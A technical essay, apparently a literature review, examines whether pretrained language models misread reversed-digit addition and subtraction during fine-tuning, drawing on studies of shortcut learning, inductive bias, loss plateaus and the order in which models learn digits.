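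Real models do reach a stage where only the carries are missing. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) found that when a small multiplication model had finished training, its remaining wrong digits were almost always off by exactly 1. Multiplication isn't identical to this case, because its carries can be larger than 1, but a model that gets a digit right except for a small mistake in the carry would be expected to make this error. *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that in five-digit addition the units digit, which needs no carry, was the fastest to learn.

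Other scores that give partial credit need careful handling. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a well-known argument that some abilities seem to appear suddenly in larger models only because exact match jumps while the loss falls smoothly. The argument uses partial-credit measures such as token edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one string into another. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) objects that this measure may reward answers for looking similar instead of for being right. In reversed addition, for example, the misread answer 1375 is two edits away from the correct 385 (delete the 1 and change the 7 to an 8), so an edit-distance score would give a model some credit for adding the wrong numbers.

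### Subtraction

The same calculation works for subtraction, with borrows in place of carries. A column borrows 1 from the next more significant place when its upper digit is too small to subtract from. If no column borrows, each output digit is the difference between the two digits in its column, so both readings give the same output. For example, the reversed problem 25−13 stands for 52−31=21, so the correct output is 12, and ordinary subtraction also gives 12. But 25−73 stands for 52−37=15, so the correct output is 51, while ordinary subtraction gives −48.

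Ordinary subtraction of equal-length numbers gives the right answer in two cases, one more than addition. The first is when every upper digit is at least as large as the one below it. The second is when every upper digit is no larger than the one below it, because both readings then give a negative answer with the same digits.

Zeros matter more in subtraction than in addition. In the reversed format, 583−123=460 becomes 385−321=064, but ordinary subtraction gives 64, without the leading zero. Similarly, 523−512=11 becomes 325−215=11, but ordinary subtraction gives 110, with a trailing zero. The two readings can produce the same string only if the two numbers have different digits in both the first and last columns.

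The first column holds the units, and one of two random digits is larger than the other in a given direction with probability 0.45. The last column holds the most significant digits, for which the probability is 4/9. The columns in between may contain equal digits, so each has probability 0.55. Doubling the result to include negative answers gives

2 × (4/9) × 0.45 × 0.55^(n−2) = 0.4 × 0.55^(n−2)

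The two readings give the same answer for 6.7 per cent of subtractions with five-digit numbers, compared with 4.0 per cent of additions under the same treatment of zeros. The ratio is 5 to 3 at every length of two digits or more. A borrow nearly always makes the readings disagree, and exceptions such as 302−291=11 are too rare to affect these figures.

The next table uses the same rule about zeros for both operations. Equal and mixed lengths are defined as before, as is reading C, which aligns the numbers on the left but takes the leftmost digit as the most significant.

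| Reading | Lengths | Addition, per cent right | Subtraction, per cent right |
|---|---|---|---|
| B: ordinary | Both numbers have 5 digits | 4.0 | 6.7 |
| B: ordinary | Equal, 5 to 12 digits | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| B: ordinary | Mixed, longer number 5 to 12 digits | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| C: left-aligned | Mixed, longer number 5 to 12 digits | 13.7 | 11.4 |

Ordinary arithmetic gives the right answer more often on reversed subtraction than on reversed addition, but the 2024 explanation works only if the opposite is true. Reading C gives the right answer slightly less often on subtraction, but only because some answers start with zeros. If the model keeps those zeros, reading C is right 13.9 per cent of the time on addition and 14.1 per cent on subtraction.

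Subtraction also has a close counterpart to reading D, the addition rule without carries. The invented pupil in *Are Agents Ready to Teach?* uses it, always taking the smaller digit from the larger. On the reversed problem 25−73, this rule gives 52, which differs from the correct 51 in one digit. The rule never produces a minus sign, so it succeeds only when the answer is positive and nothing needs borrowing. If the model writes a digit for every column, including zeros, the rule gets (4/9) × 0.55^(n−1) of problems with two n-digit numbers right, the same share as reading D in addition.

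None of these rules gives a model much more credit for misreading addition than for misreading subtraction. If the contrast in the 2024 explanation is real, it doesn't come from exact-match scoring under a fixed wrong reading.

### The minus sign

Zhang-Li and colleagues base their argument on the sign of the answer. A model that misreads the digit order determines the sign from the wrong end of the numbers. For two random numbers of equal length, the digits at one end are almost unrelated to those at the other, so the misreading gives the right sign about half the time. For five-digit numbers, the rate is within 0.1 percentage points of 50 per cent.

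If a misreading subtracts the first number from the second instead of the second from the first, the answer has the wrong sign and only about one in ten of its digits is correct, which is what guessing would achieve. For example, a column with a difference of 3 now has a difference of −3, which gives a 7 instead of a 3 if neither calculation borrows into that column. The two digits match only if the difference is 0, 5 or −5, which happens one time in five, and either both calculations borrow into that column or neither does.

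However, this argument depends heavily on the lengths of the numbers. If one number has more digits, it is normally the larger one in both readings, so ordinary subtraction gets the sign right. The sign can be wrong only when the longer number begins with a 0 in its reversed form. When the lengths differ by one digit, the sign is wrong about 5 per cent of the time, and when they differ by more, it is almost never wrong. With mixed lengths, ordinary subtraction would give the right sign in 89 per cent of problems whose longer number has five digits, and in 95 per cent of those whose longer number has twelve.

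Under reading C, the extra digits of the longer number fall at the right-hand end, where they have the lowest place values. The sign then depends on the first characters, whatever the lengths, and is right only about half the time. For data with mixed lengths, the sign argument therefore depends on reading C. For ordinary subtraction, the argument is strong only if most pairs have equal lengths.

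Ordinary addition has a version of the sign problem too. When the leftmost digits sum to 10 or more, the answer gets an extra 1 at the front, as in 1375 for 385, which pushes all the later digits out of place. This happens in about half of all problems with numbers of equal length. A wrong sign in subtraction is therefore no more damaging or common than the extra 1 in addition.

A better argument for the role of the sign starts with a model that has learned to line up reversed numbers but hasn't yet learned which end is the most significant. When adding, such a model can always write the first digit correctly, because it is the sum of the first digit of each number, with no carry. When subtracting, it has to write the sign first, and it can only guess which sign is right. Even if it got every digit right whenever it guessed the correct sign, it would score only about 50 per cent.

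This difficulty barely affects the training loss. Guessing between a positive and a negative answer at even odds adds 1 bit, and training then supplies the correct sign before scoring the digits. In a test, the model has to produce the sign itself. Quirke and colleagues found that their models worked out the digits by attending to the sign already written in the answer, though they could have used the same internal signal that determines the sign. In a model that works like this, a wrong sign would lead to wrong digits as well.

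Choosing the sign is difficult even for a model that hasn't learned a digit order in pretraining. Lee and colleagues trained small models from scratch to subtract with written steps. A version that first identified the larger number and swapped the two if necessary did considerably worse than one that subtracted column by column and handled negative results at the end. In most of its errors, the first version chose the wrong number as the larger one but did the later steps correctly. These models had seen no big-endian text in pretraining, so their errors can't have come from a format mismatch.

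Pretraining could also contribute because pretrained models often omit the minus sign even in ordinary arithmetic, as Jobanputra and colleagues found. A model that misreads the digits and also leaves out every minus sign would get only the positive answers right. For five-digit numbers, that lowers the success rate of ordinary subtraction from 6.7 to 3.3 per cent, slightly below the 4.0 per cent for addition. For reading C with mixed lengths, it lowers the rate from 11.4 to 5.7 per cent, against 13.7 for addition. This last combination is the only one here that gives addition a clear advantage, and it depends partly on the missing minus signs, which have nothing to do with digit order.

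Models that leave out the minus sign may still have compared the numbers correctly. Jobanputra and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers that take a model's internal activity as input, to predict whether the answer to a subtraction should be negative. The probes were right in at least 99 per cent of cases on all three models, even though those models seldom wrote the sign. A similar probe could test the 2024 explanation directly. For the reversed problem 25−73, the answer is negative under ordinary subtraction and positive under the correct reading. Researchers could train a probe on ordinary problems, then apply it to a model in the first steps of fine-tuning to see which sign the model has computed, whether or not it writes one.

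## Why a pretrained model tries the familiar reading first

Ordinary addition gets most reversed problems wrong, so if a model starts fine-tuning with that reading, it must be because of what it learned earlier. Pretraining can give a model an inductive bias, which is a preference among rules that fit the same data.

### Initial preference against evidence

Imagine a learner that considers only two readings, the familiar one and the correct one, and updates the odds between them by Bayes' rule. Each training example multiplies the odds by the probability that the familiar reading gives to the right answer, divided by the probability that the correct reading gives to it. Taking logarithms turns this into a subtraction:

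log₂ (odds of familiar to correct after n examples) = k − n · d

The initial preference k is in bits, so 1 bit means odds of 2 to 1 in favour of the familiar reading, and 10 bits mean about 1,000 to 1. The extra loss d is how many more bits of training loss the familiar reading has than the correct reading on an average example.

If k is 1,000 bits and d is 4 bits, both invented numbers, the preference lasts 1,000/4 = 250 examples. The odds still favour the familiar reading by 16 to 1 after 249 examples, and they favour the correct one by 16 to 1 after 251, so the learner keeps the familiar reading for a long time and then switches within a few examples. I have no basis for the value of k, but 4 bits is a realistic size for d, because it is about the loss that remains on a five-digit sum if a model adds every column correctly but can't tell where the carries are.

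Only examples on which the two readings give different answers contribute to d. When the answers match, as on 321+654, the losses are equal and the odds don't change. If one example in a hundred separates the readings, and each of those adds 4 bits to the familiar reading's loss, d falls to 0.04 and the same preference lasts 25,000 examples. A training set of only carry-free sums of equal-length numbers would never reduce the preference. Pretraining can therefore decide between readings that the fine-tuning data barely separates. Random reversed additions separate them much more clearly.

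The delay also depends on how confident the familiar reading is. Suppose it assigns probability 0.99 to each digit it predicts and splits the remaining 0.01 evenly among the other nine. Each wrong digit then adds log₂ 900, or about 9.8 bits, of loss. An answer with four wrong digits adds about 39 bits, so 26 such examples outweigh the 1,000-bit preference. A misreading lasts longer if it leaves more probability for other answers.

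### Where gradient descent departs from the toy model

Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights, can change a reading in parts instead of updating the odds of complete readings. For example, a model can learn to line up reversed numbers on the left while still carrying to the left. Gradient descent also updates the weights on an example every time it appears in training, whereas Bayes' rule counts it once. A higher learning rate can shorten the delay before the model learns the correct reading, without any additional evidence.

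The toy model also assumes that the correct reading is already available and only has to become stronger than the familiar one. A model that has rarely seen reversed numbers may have to learn much of the procedure first. Slow progress could then mean that the model is still learning how to do the task, even if it no longer misreads it.

Some features are also faster to learn than others. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, analyse this with the neural tangent kernel, which describes how a training step on one example changes a network's output on others. For a very wide network trained on squared error, the kernel splits the task into independent features, and the error that remains on feature i after training time t is

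(initial error on feature i) × e^(−ηλᵢt)

where η is the learning rate and λᵢ is larger for features that the network learns more easily. If one feature has ten times the λ of another, the network has removed 99 per cent of the error on the fast feature when 63 per cent of the error on the slow one remains. Here the faster feature dominates early predictions even though training improves both from the start.

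Despite these differences, a formula much like the toy model describes some real networks well. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, trained small transformers on mixtures of simple tasks. In one setting, each training sequence was a series of balls drawn from one of a fixed set of urns, and the network had to predict the next ball. It could memorize the urns and work out which one it was facing, or it could estimate the proportions from the draws alone. The networks behaved like a weighted average of the two strategies, with these log odds in favour of memorizing:

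γ · N^(1−α) · ΔL − ΔK^β

N is the number of training steps, ΔL is the amount by which memorizing lowers the average loss, and ΔK^β is a penalty for the greater complexity of memorizing. Early in training the penalty dominates, so the networks use the simpler strategy, but the evidence can outweigh the penalty later. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted only α, β and γ to the networks' behaviour. On a linear regression task, the formula accounted for 97 per cent of the variation in the networks' predictions.

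In this formula, the evidence grows more slowly than the number of steps. With invented values of α = 0.5 and γ = 1, a 1,000-bit preference would last 62,500 steps against 4 bits of extra loss, since 4 × √62,500 = 1,000. The simple subtraction could therefore greatly underestimate the number of steps.

These networks had no pretraining, and their initial preference was for the simpler strategy. The results support the idea that evidence gradually outweighs an initial preference, but they don't show that pretraining can supply that preference. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) notes that theorists have worked out this kind of trade-off for Bayesian inference but not for deep learning in general.

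### Early experiments with ambiguous fine-tuning data

Experiments linking pretraining to the choice between readings use grammar, images and other tasks, but none tests digit order. Two studies from 2020 and 2021 established the basic design. They fine-tuned models on data that fit both an intended rule and a shortcut, then varied the share of examples that contradicted the shortcut.

*Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021) tries to explain a puzzling error made by BERT, a language model released in 2018. After fine-tuning to classify whether one sentence implies another, BERT tended to answer yes whenever the two shared their words. For example, it labelled "the lawyer followed the judge" as implying "the judge followed the lawyer". It did so even though the correct answer was no in 10 per cent of the training examples with such overlap,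 and even though other researchers had shown that BERT's internal activity encodes who followed whom.

The proposed explanation is that a model's choice depends on both the evidence and how easily it can extract each feature. To measure extractability, Lovering and colleagues trained a model to detect a feature one block of examples at a time, recorded its loss on each block before training on it, and added up the losses. The total, in bits, is low for a feature the model learns quickly.

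They first tried this with a small network that had no pretraining and classified sequences of ten numbers. The shortcut was always the presence of the number 2, which took about 400 bits to learn. When the intended rule was the presence of the number 1, which took about 300 bits, the network learned it perfectly once 0.1 per cent of the training examples contradicted the shortcut. When the rule was that the first and last numbers match, which took about 398,000 bits, the network kept making errors even when a large share of the examples contradicted the shortcut.

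They then fine-tuned pretrained models to recognize grammatical sentences, using 20 pairs of an intended feature and a shortcut. In one pair, the intended feature was agreement between subject and verb, and the shortcut a singular noun just before the verb. "The piano teachers of the lawyer wound the handyman" has both features. Changing "wound" to "wounds" makes the sentence ungrammatical but leaves the singular noun "lawyer" before the verb, so a model relying on the shortcut would misclassify it.

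For each pair, Lovering and colleagues found the smallest share of contradicting examples that brought the model close to perfect performance. The easier the intended feature was to extract relative to the shortcut, the smaller this share tended to be. The rank correlation was −0.82 for BERT, −0.67 for T5 and only −0.50 for GPT-2, which, like Llama 2, predicts text from left to right. When the intended feature was the easier one, models could learn it without any contradicting examples. Lovering and colleagues note that these correlations don't establish a cause. Establishing one would require making a feature easier to extract before fine-tuning and seeing whether the model then used it more.

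Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) varied the amount of pretraining text in *Learning Which Features Matter*. They pretrained twelve versions of RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, on between 1 million and 1 billion words, and also tested the published RoBERTa-base, whose pretraining text they estimate at 30 billion words. They fine-tuned each model on 20 tasks whose labels fitted both a grammatical rule and a surface rule. In one task, every sentence labelled 1 had a main verb ending in "-ing" (the grammatical rule) and contained the word "the" (the surface rule), while sentences labelled 0 had neither. They also replaced up to 1 per cent of the about 10,000 training sentences with sentences whose labels fitted only the grammatical rule.

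| Pretraining text | Share of contradicting sentences at which most models switch to the grammatical rule |
|---|---|
| 1 million words | Switch still incomplete at 1 per cent |
| 10 million or 100 million words | Between 0.3 and 1 per cent |
| 1 billion words | Between 0.1 and 0.3 per cent |
| About 30 billion words | Switch already under way at 0 per cent |

Most of the models could detect the grammatical features when the training data was unambiguous, including many that relied on the surface rule when the data was ambiguous. According to Warstadt and colleagues, models learn to represent such features early but need most of the remaining pretraining before they rely on them over surface features. RoBERTa-base usually ignored the word "the" even when its presence matched the labels perfectly, though it often relied on the surface rule in other tasks.

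More pretraining helped here because the intended rules concerned grammar, which a model can learn from ordinary text. But ordinary text also contains many numbers written with the most significant digit first, so more pretraining could push a model towards the wrong reading of a sum written with its digits reversed.

The number of contradicting examples makes a long-lasting misreading less likely. A few dozen contradicting sentences were enough to change the behaviour of the models pretrained on 1 billion words. In Zhang-Li and colleagues' smallest training sets, more than 1,200 of the 1,250 additions would contradict ordinary addition. If digit order worked like the sentence tasks, the model should have abandoned the ordinary reading well before the end of training. The comparison is loose, though, because RoBERTa only had to choose between two features it could already detect, while reversed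 addition also requires a new procedure.

### Later evidence from language models

Later training can change the preference too. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) tested two GPT-3 models with prompts whose examples fitted two rules. When the labels matched both the sentiment of a text and a surface feature, such as its length or whether it contained the word "food", both models mostly followed the sentiment. On tasks with pairs of sentences, the original model leaned towards shallow features such as shared words, while a version further trained on instructions tended to follow the meaning. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) extended the work of Lovering and colleagues to training by reward and found that it favours features that are easier to extract.

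In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) gave pretrained models the same information either in the prompt or through fine-tuning. Overall, the models generalized more flexibly from the prompt. A model that reads reversed sums correctly when the prompt contains examples could therefore still misread them early in fine-tuning, so a prompt-based test can't rule out that misreading.

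*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) tried to separate the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning on cognitive biases, which are systematic errors of judgement like those psychologists find in people. It compared two model families, OLMo and T5, that differ in both. It also measured how much the bias scores varied between training runs that differed only by chance. A study of digit order would need the same check, because a small difference between two learning curves may be no larger than the difference between two runs of the same method.

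*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment* (2026) comes closer to the comparison that Zhang-Li and colleagues did not make, because it changes the pretraining data directly. Its artificial tasks each have a standard rule and a variant, and the variant makes up between 32.5 and 100 per cent of the pretraining data. Eight steps of fine-tuning then teach the model the variant of one task in one domain. For a hard task, the variant spread further to other domains when pretraining had contained more of it. The change in those domains rose from about 0.20 to about 0.37 of the change in the trained domain. For an easy task, the pretraining mixture made little difference.

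If number formats behaved the same way, the pretraining format would matter more for operations that are hard to learn. But this experiment measures how far a newly learned rule spreads, and a model could learn a rule slowly and still apply it widely.

A sudden change in behaviour can also be misleading. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) studied models that had picked up harmful behaviour from narrow fine-tuning. A few good examples seemed to remove the behaviour almost at once, but much of this effect came from a difference in response length in the training data. Once the lengths matched, the models again went through repeated cycles of getting worse and recovering. A sudden rise in accuracy on reversed sums would likewise need to be checked for surface cues before being taken as a change in the model's reading of the task.

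### Protection from shortcuts, and how models lose it

Pretraining can protect an image classifier against a shortcut. Lim and colleagues trained a network, ResNet-18, to tell dogs from cats on pictures in which 95 per cent of the cats but only 5 per cent of the dogs were dark. They measured the availability of a set of labels, which is how closely the labels match the features that the network learns fastest. Without pretraining, labels based on colour were more available than the true labels, and the network relied on colour. After pretraining on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the true labels were more available, and the network relied mostly on the kind of animal.

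ImageNet contains pictures of dogs and cats, so this pretraining suited the task unusually well. The same pretrained network still learned the shortcut on two other datasets. In one of them, most waterbirds appear in front of water and most landbirds in front of land. The network recognized 93 per cent of waterbirds on water but only 47 per cent of those on land. Pretraining protects a model from shortcuts if it makes the right feature easy to learn, which pretraining on general images doesn't guarantee.

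Protection can also disappear quickly. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, added artificial textures to photographs of ten kinds of object. They first trained networks on images whose texture told them nothing about the object, then fine-tuned them on images whose texture predicted it very well. To see which cue the networks used, they tested them on images in which the object and the texture pointed to different answers:

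| Stage of training | Chose the object, per cent | Chose the texture, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Before shortcut-rich fine-tuning | 30.5 | 6.8 |
| After 1 epoch | 4.7 | 82.7 |
| After 48 epochs | 0.0 | 100.0 |

The networks were still poor at recognizing objects when fine-tuning began, which probably explains why they changed so quickly. Relying on texture was an easy way to reduce the loss, and little in the training data discouraged it. Ordinary addition isn't an easy way to reduce the loss on random reversed sums. The result is more relevant to a model that has learned the right number format and then trains on data that rewards another rule, because such a model may lose its earlier advantage.

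### How many bits a model needs to adapt

The 1,000-bit preference in the toy model is invented, but researchers have measured a related quantity. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, define the complexity of a task T at a score δ, given a model with weights θ, as

C(T_δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on T when it can use θ

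The less added information a model needs to do a task, the lower this number is. No procedure can find the shortest program for certain, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues wrote many programs and recorded the shortest they found for each score, which makes every figure an upper bound. Some programs contain a compressed prompt, some contain LoRA weights, and some contain training examples for fine-tuning the model. The model itself compresses these examples, so an example takes up more space when the model assigns it a lower probability.

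On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the pretrained models initially solved between 2.6 and 29.6 per cent of the problems. A program of 4,358 bits raised the score of the largest model, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2 per cent. The smaller Olmo3-7B needed about 5 million bits to reach its best score. After post-training, which turns a pretrained model into an assistant, programs longer than about 10,000 bits barely improved scores, perhaps partly because the post-training data included GSM8K's training problems.

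A few thousand bits is not much evidence. If reversed addition also required 4,358 bits and each training example supplied 4, about 1,090 examples would be enough, which is slightly fewer than the smallest training sets in the 2024 experiment contained. This is only an illustration, because the tasks differ and gradient descent may use evidence less efficiently than this calculation implies. The program length also does not include the work of finding the program.

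The method of Vergara-Browne and colleagues would suit arithmetic with reversed digits, which they didn't test. Researchers could measure the complexity of ordinary and reversed addition for the same model at the same score. The difference would give a rough estimate of k, the initial preference in the toy model. Repeating the measurement on a model pretrained on numbers with reversed digits would show how much of that preference comes from the digit order in pretraining.

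## What a wrong reading does to the learning curve

If a pretrained model begins fine-tuning by reading reversed sums as ordinary ones, it should at first solve the problems on which the two readings agree and almost no others. Its accuracy should plateau near that level until the examples on which the readings differ outweigh its initial preference, and then rise quickly. If the readings agree on fewer problems, accuracy should start lower and begin to rise sooner, because a larger share of the examples contradicts the wrong reading.

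Based on the rates calculated earlier, exact match would plateau at about 4 per cent for ordinary addition on two five-digit numbers and at about 14 per cent for the left-aligned misreading on mixed lengths. A plateau at 4 per cent is hard to tell from zero on most plots.

Those rates also imply that the plateau should last about as long for subtraction as for addition. In the toy model, if each discriminating example adds the same extra loss, the delay is inversely proportional to the share of such examples. For the left-aligned misreading, that share is 86.3 per cent in addition and 88.6 per cent in subtraction, so the plateau would last 3 per cent longer for addition. If the model also left out every minus sign, it would last 9 per cent longer. A much larger gap between the two curves would need another cause, such as a stronger initial preference for the misreading in addition or a larger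 loss on each misread subtraction.

These predictions are for curves over training steps, but the 2024 addition and subtraction curves compare training set sizes. Models without any pretraining can also show early partial success, a plateau and a late rise, so these shapes alone aren't enough to conclude that a model has misread its task.

### Plateaus without pretraining

The small transformer that Lee and colleagues trained from random starting weights went rapidly from failing at three-digit addition to doing it perfectly as the number of training examples grew. In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) studied what happens inside such models before the jump. In their main task, a model receives sixteen numbers and must copy the first, then add each neighbouring pair, keeping the remainder after division by 17. For example, if the input begins 3, 5, 16, the output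 begins 3, 8, 4. Every training step used 256 new sequences, so the models couldn't succeed by memorizing a fixed set.

The loss barely moved between steps 50 and 150 and then fell sharply. During this plateau, the model had already found a partial solution. It copied the first number correctly, but most of its other outputs were repetitions. By about step 50, roughly 80 per cent of its outputs were the same as the next one, and its internal states at different positions had become almost parallel.

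The share of attention that went to the relevant inputs rose gradually from the start, even during the plateau, when the loss stayed flat. To test whether attention was the bottleneck, Gopalani and Hu multiplied the attention on the relevant inputs by 10 during training, and the model learned sooner. When they multiplied it by 0.5 or 0.2, the plateau lasted longer. The plateau disappeared when they gave the model the attention weights and embeddings from a finished run and retrained the rest. Giving it the finished embeddings alone, or the finished layers that process each position separately, had little effect.

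They found a similar pattern in addition with reversed answers. On numbers of up to four digits, the model's partial solution was the final carry, the 0 or 1 that it writes last. On a task that asks for a list in a specified new order, the partial solution was a wrong rule that copied the right numbers in the wrong order.

The attention experiments suggest how a format mismatch could lengthen a plateau. A pretrained model may already attend to the digits that matter in ordinary addition. In a reversed sum, it would have to attend to the left for the carry, and to different operand digits when the lengths differ. Gopalani and Hu didn't test this, because they changed attention only in models without pretraining. They also measured how parallel the internal states of large models are during pretraining. In OLMo-2 7B, the average similarity fell from about 0.93 at step 150 to 0.43 at step 600,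 so the states have probably stopped being parallel long before anyone fine-tunes the fully pretrained model.

Some plateaus never end. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025), Bai, Pres and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer to multiply four-digit numbers with all digits reversed. It quickly learned the units, tens and most significant digit of the product, and later the hundreds. It never learned the four digits in between, and its exact match stayed below 1 per cent. A larger, twelve-layer model did no better. Each middle digit depends on many products of input digits, and the model had converged on a solution that left out some of them. When Bai and colleagues added a training target that made the model track the running sum, it learned the task perfectly.

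Number format can determine whether a plateau is permanent, even when the model has not previously learned a conflicting format. In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, a small model trained from scratch on multiplication reached 89 per cent exact match with spaces between the digits and 1 per cent without them. With spaces, it learned the outer digits first and the middle ones last, but without spaces it never learned the middle ones. *Language Models are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic* (2024) found the same weakness in pretrained models. Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B got more than 95 per cent of the first and last digits of a product right, but only about 10 per cent of the middle ones.

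The random seed can also change the shape of a learning curve. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) trained transformers from scratch on three-digit addition. With one seed, test accuracy jumped after 1.5 to 2 billion tokens, but with another seed and the same optimizer, it stayed at chance. On nine-digit addition, the curves rose smoothly. The paper also fine-tuned two 300-million-parameter models on addition, one pretrained on the original text and the other on an altered version. The first learned faster, and its internal representations of numbers had developed a regular geometric structure that the second model's lacked. Pretraining can therefore affect how fast a model learns arithmetic by preparing it better or worse for the task, even if the model doesn't misread the format.

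### The highest digit first

The reversed format is meant to let a model work from the units upwards, but Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (*Shattered Compositionality*, 2026) found that small transformers learn the digits in the opposite order. They trained a model of 10.6 million weights from scratch on a million sums of four numbers, each between 0 and 999, such as 349+102+382+907=1740. The model learned to predict the thousands digit first, then the hundreds, the tens and finally the units.

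Reversing the answer, so that 1740 becomes 0471, didn't change the order in which the model learned the digits. The model now wrote the units first but still learned them last. It also needed more training than the model with ordinary answers, and its errors fell in sharper steps. The order was the same when Zhao and colleagues also reversed the operands, as in the 2024 experiment. It was also the same with scrambled answer digits, other random seeds, sums of two numbers, and models of 20 million and 100 million weights.

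#### The mutual-information account

Zhao and colleagues explain the order with mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity helps to predict another. Mutual information is zero when the two quantities are independent.

Knowing only that the first number ends in 7 doesn't help to predict the units digit of the answer, because the last digit of the other three numbers' total is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9. The mutual information between a single operand digit and the units digit of the answer is therefore zero, and the same is true for the tens and hundreds digits.

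The thousands digit is different, because larger numbers make larger totals. It is 0 in about 14 per cent of sums when the first number is below 100, but in only about one sum in 23,000 when the first number is 900 or more. A model can learn this pattern without knowing how to add.

The thousands digit is also the carry out of the hundreds column, and knowing a column's carry makes each operand digit in that column help predict the answer digit. For example, if the hundreds column produces no carry, its total is at most 9, so if the first number has a 9 there, the hundreds digit of the answer must also be 9. Zhao and colleagues prove that, given the carry out of a column, the mutual information between an operand digit and the answer digit in that column is always above zero. On their account, the model first learns the thousands digit from the simple signal, and can then use the carry to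 learn the hundreds digit, and so on down to the units.

The proof covers one operand digit at a time. Together, the four units digits determine the answer's units digit, so the information is in the data from the start. The account therefore depends on the assumption that models learn signals from single digits more easily than signals that require several digits at once. This is plausible, but the theorem doesn't establish it.

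To compare the account with real training, Zhao and colleagues calculated the same quantities from the model's predictions. Each rose to its level in the data at about the time the loss fell sharply. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because a model that has just learned a digit must reproduce that digit's statistics, however it learned the digit.

#### Removing a digit

A better test is to remove the signal that should come first. Zhao and colleagues replaced one digit of the training answers with a random one and checked whether the model could still learn the others. With reversed answers, the results were:

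| Randomized digit | What the model learned |
|---|---|
| Thousands | None of the lower digits, even after hundreds of thousands of steps |
| Hundreds | The thousands, but the tens only partly and the units not at all |
| Tens | The thousands, hundreds and units |
| Units | All the higher digits |

The first row is surprising because the correct procedure for the units, tens and hundreds never uses the thousands digit, which comes last in the reversed answer. Noise from the random digits could have disrupted training, so Zhao and colleagues also trained a model on correct answers with the thousands digit excluded from the loss. After 800,000 steps, it still got each lower digit wrong about 90 per cent of the time, as it would by guessing.

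The third row fits the account less well. If each digit depended on the one above it, randomizing the tens should have stopped the model from learning the units, but it didn't. The dependence was also weaker when answers were in ordinary order. Randomizing the hundreds delayed learning of the tens from about 25,000 steps to 125,000 and of the units from about 40,000 to 200,000, but the model still learned both. Learning the higher digits clearly helps the model learn the lower ones, but it doesn't have to learn them in strict sequence.

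#### Tests on pretrained models

Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned Pythia-1B, a pretrained model with a billion weights, on sums of four numbers. It solved none of them before fine-tuning. Over 200,000 steps it learned the highest digit first, as the small models had, but never reached perfect accuracy. The experiment used only ordinary digit order, so it can't show how a format mismatch affects learning. But it shows that a pretrained model can also learn the highest digit first, so the Llama 2 model in the 2024 experiment might have learned reversed sums in a similar order for reasons unrelated to misreading them.

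Their other test on pretrained models involved no training. They added up to six extra terms to each of 50 word problems. All ten models became less accurate as the problems grew, often because they left out a term or counted one twice. This shows that pretrained models have trouble with long sums, but it doesn't show how they learn a new number format.

#### Disagreement about the order

Other studies partly disagree about which digits models learn first. *Principled Understanding of Generalization for Generative Transformer Models in Arithmetic Reasoning Tasks* (2024) also found that transformers started with the higher digits of a sum, but they eventually predicted the lower ones more accurately. Qiu, Li and colleagues instead found that models learned the units digit fastest. In *Understanding Addition in Transformers* (2023), the units digit quickly reached the lowest loss once the model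 had learned how to compute it. In a middle column, the model learned to add the two digits before it learned to use the carry reliably.

That last result makes a misreading harder to diagnose. A model that can add the digits in a column but can't yet handle carries will do much better on problems without carries, whether or not it was pretrained. The same gap would appear if a pretrained model used ordinary addition on reversed numbers of equal length.

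### Learning from correct prefixes

In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) showed that a model can learn shortcuts from correct prefixes, the earlier answer tokens it sees during training.

The main task is to write the path from a start to a goal. Several separate paths lead out from a central point, and the model receives the start, the goal and a shuffled list of all the links. To choose the first step, it has to look ahead to see where each path ends. Every later step is easy if the previous one is given, because only one link leads onwards. The model quickly learns to look up that link. After that, training on the later steps no longer teaches it to work out the whole path, so it has to learn the first step without that help.

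Models trained this way picked the first step at random. They solved about 49 per cent of the problems with two paths and about 19 per cent with five. The pretrained GPT-2 Large did no better than a small model without pretraining. When Bachmann and Nagarajan supplied a randomly chosen first step, the models nearly always followed that path to its end, even if it was wrong.

Two changes to the training removed the problem in some or all cases. The first was to have the models write the path backwards from the goal, which made every step a simple lookup. They then solved nearly all the problems, except on the graphs with the most paths, where only GPT-2 Large succeeded. The second was to replace the correct prefix with meaningless placeholder tokens, so the models could no longer use it to cheat. This was harder to learn, but GPT-2 Large solved several types of graph almost perfectly.

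This kind of cheating can produce the same learning curve as a misreading. The model gets most tokens right in training, but the accuracy of the answers it generates on its own stays at a predictable level, such as one half when there are two paths. A plateau at the score of a known wrong rule is therefore not enough to show that the rule came from pretraining.

Bachmann and Nagarajan also tested three-digit addition with a small model that had not been pretrained. During training, accuracy rose fastest with reversed answers, more slowly with placeholders and slowest with ordinary answers. They suspect that the model cheats somewhat in the ordinary format, because the leading digits of a sum contain clues about the next ones. For example, when two random digits add up to 10 or more, the units digit of the sum is 0 in 20 per cent of cases, compared with less than 2 per cent when the sum is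 below 10. They add that the cheat is harder to identify precisely in addition than in the path task.

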